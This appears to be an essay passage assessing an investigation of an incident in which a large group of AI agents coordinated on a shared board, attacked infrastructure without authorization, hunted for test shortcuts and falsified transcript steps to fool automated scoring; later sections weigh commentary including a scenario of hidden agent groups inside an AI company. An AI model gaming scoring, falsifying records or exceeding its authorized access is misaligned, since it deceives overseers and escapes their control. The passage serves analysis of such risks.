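Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Their reason is that some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing but gave the others useful information.

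This is a more convincing reason than the number of agents. When an agent submits its answer or breaks its own environment, its run ends, so it can't use what that step revealed. Agents still running can, if the result reaches them. A group can therefore learn from experiments that would be useless to a lone agent with only one run.

Some agents recruited others for these experiments and pressured those that hesitated. One agent with a very large remaining budget objected that it would be giving up its chance of passing, then agreed, with the words "Sacrifice rational." It had also reasoned that this chance might already be close to zero, so by its own estimate it gave up little. But the agent that had first proposed a certain kind of experiment prepared to run it, then withdrew because it decided that the risk to its own task was too high.

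But the same information might be available without a self-organizing group. An engineer could run one agent many times in a row and save its notes after each run. To find out what organization adds, researchers would need to compare the group with such a series, and with agents that share a notebook but can't assign work, all with the same token budget, and no one has made either comparison. The group's 1,200 agents probably used billions of tokens, since transcripts often ran to many millions.

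The attack shows both individual skill and cooperation. The board's founder posted that it wanted access to certain data. A day later, another agent took up the request and made the first two breakthroughs. Others reproduced its work, a different agent made the third breakthrough, and hundreds then built on that result. This sequence resembles the relay of solvers in Hong and Page's model, but it doesn't show that the relay was necessary. The agent that made the first two breakthroughs might have made the third with more time.

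The group also made a serious mistake together. Within hours, it had found a shortcut that would have passed the test as OpenAI ran it. But the agents inferred from the published description of the test that the scoring included a further check, and they spent days trying to defeat it. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI never used the check. A single agent that had submitted the shortcut would have scored better than one that waited for the group to finish.

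The group did correct other mistakes. When the agents' environments began to restart without explanation, one theory was that they were running out of memory. Agents whose memory had not been full reported this, and the theory lost support. One agent predicted when the next restarts would come, and others quickly pointed out that the prediction was wrong. Any agent on the board could observe a restart, but agents got almost no feedback about the scoring because their runs ended when they submitted. The shared record seems to have helped the group correct errors only where new evidence kept coming in.

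### How reliable is the investigation?

The basic counts are fairly reliable, because they come from the record of the message board. The investigators traced a random sample of messages to their authors and concluded that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages.

The transcripts are less useful for explaining why agents cooperated. OpenAI selected most of them by searching for agents that had used the main board, so the transcripts can't show why most agents in the test never joined, or whether those that joined passed more often than those that worked alone. About 7% of the transcripts also contain steps that agents falsified, although the cases investigators found were small and obvious tests.

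The investigators could read only a small part of the material themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was analyzing, and they warn that its choice of examples may "exaggerate the impressiveness and coordination of agent activities". The model had also taken part in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them, though they saw no specific case of lying. Any exaggeration would particularly weaken their judgment that the group achieved more than one agent could, because that judgment depends on how impressive the group's projects were.

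They also had no access to the research model behind most of the activity, which OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own researchers. They therefore could not rerun the test with the shared place to write removed to see what the agents would do instead.

Critics have objected to the terms OpenAI set for the investigation. OpenAI limited it to certain dates and seven questions, and could remove any information that was not already public. Some considered the team too small and the questions too narrow. Others refused to call the investigation independent because the investigators' access to future incidents depends on OpenAI's goodwill.

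Wijk and colleagues partly concede this. They write that they knew they risked discouraging companies from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. They still stand by their conclusions, and say that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions except where noted. OpenAI also invited them back twice and eventually increased the collection from about 285 transcripts to about 1,300.

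The restrictions probably did more harm by keeping questions out of the report than by affecting its answers. One question OpenAI excluded was how the behavior arose in training. Training is the main alternative to spontaneous cooperation between agents as an explanation, and most of the public evidence about it comes from OpenAI, whose conduct is also in question.

### Swarm, tribe or engineering failure

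Much of the public argument was about the words people used to describe the incident. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote a popular essay that Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* describes as an epic drama about three successive "civilizations" of bots. In Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026), the neuroscientist Anil Seth replied that agents follow their code, "just as water finds its way down a slope". The economist Christian Catalini attributed the behavior to training that had repeatedly rewarded models for solving such problems. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who helped Patel with his research, agreed that the agents aren't human but said it is extremely hard to discuss the incident without language that makes them sound human.

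The terms "assignment" and "veto" are harmless because they refer to messages that anyone can look up, along with what agents did after reading them. "Excitement" is harder to verify. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it found the board, but a model trained on human writing could produce those words without feeling anything.

*AI: the swarm is here* (Baronchelli, 2026) avoids this problem by leaving feelings out. Baronchelli, who also worked on the naming game experiments, calls the incident "collective cognition" and insists that it was not an awakening. He means that the agents pooled memory, discoveries and work so the group could know and do things together, which doesn't require the agents or the group to be conscious. The two detailed reports, published later, support his description. But it would also fit any team with a shared notebook, even one that does worse than its best member.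 It also leaves open how well the group thought, and the days spent on a nonexistent check are a reason to doubt that it thought well.

Ananthaswamy is wary of both commercial hype and reflexive dismissal. He asks whether interaction among hundreds of agents made possible an attack that each was unlikely to manage alone, and he thinks this is reasonable to expect. He compares the agents to social insects but uses the word "emergence" cautiously.

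He describes a mathematical result that fits the incident better than the comparison with insects does. Researchers in Canada and Germany showed that simple agents following simple rules can be equivalent to one larger agent that acts in many environments at once. The OpenAI agents were not simple, but most were copies of one model, each in its own environment, with a shared memory. A group like this might try far more things than one agent could, without being any better at reasoning about the results.

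Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, argues that the agents were a tribe and not a swarm. He defines a swarm as a group whose members react to their neighbors, and a tribe as one with shared norms, ideals that lead members to make sacrifices, and institutions that outlast individuals. The holds and vetoes, the risky experiments and the signatures fit the description of a tribe quite well. After July 13, a new set of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the signatures, so at least one custom passed to later members.

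Morris goes too far when he writes that these behaviors "emerged spontaneously", in the same steps as in human evolution. LLMs train on a vast number of written accounts of tribes, which human ancestors did not have, and OpenAI had also rewarded its models for working together. Morris also compares the agents' falsified records with the way human communities manage their reputations, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' stated aim was to deceive the automatic scoring, with only rare and weak signs of reasoning about how to deceive people. Signed messages, Morris's example of an institution, made up less than 1% of the messages.

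Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, rejects the claim that the agents acted on their own. In the AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, she blames OpenAI for neglecting basic engineering. She argues that claims of autonomy or intent let the company avoid responsibility while making its products seem powerful. OpenAI's report does describe the incident as the first known case of an "automated agent collective" attacking without authorization, which makes its agents sound capable.

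Better engineering could well have prevented the incident, but that doesn't explain what the agents did once they could communicate. Rao makes a similar point and separates three kinds of autonomy. He sees no evidence that the agents invented an ultimate goal of their own, but they clearly made their own plans and, to some extent, created their own organization. This distinction is useful because Khlaaf can be right about the cause of the incident while Baronchelli is right about the coordination that followed.

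Cotra, speaking for herself and not for METR, considers the incident more than halfway from the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier to an AI takeover that would begin inside an AI company. She expects that within another six months, leading agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of agents running inside such a company, but she does not predict a takeover by then.

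"Halfway" is hard to assess without a scale, but the evidence supports part of Cotra's concern. The agents helped one another somewhat to their own disadvantage, and some passed on their work as their own runs ended. They did little to hide from people, though she thinks they easily could have if they had focused on it. How likely such a group is to form again may depend on the software around the models. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, models were less likely to compromise infrastructure, by a factor of up to 100 or more, when they ran with the instructions and harness of its commercial products. Those experiments measured attacks rather than cooperation, so agents in the commercial harness might still form a group and use it for something else.
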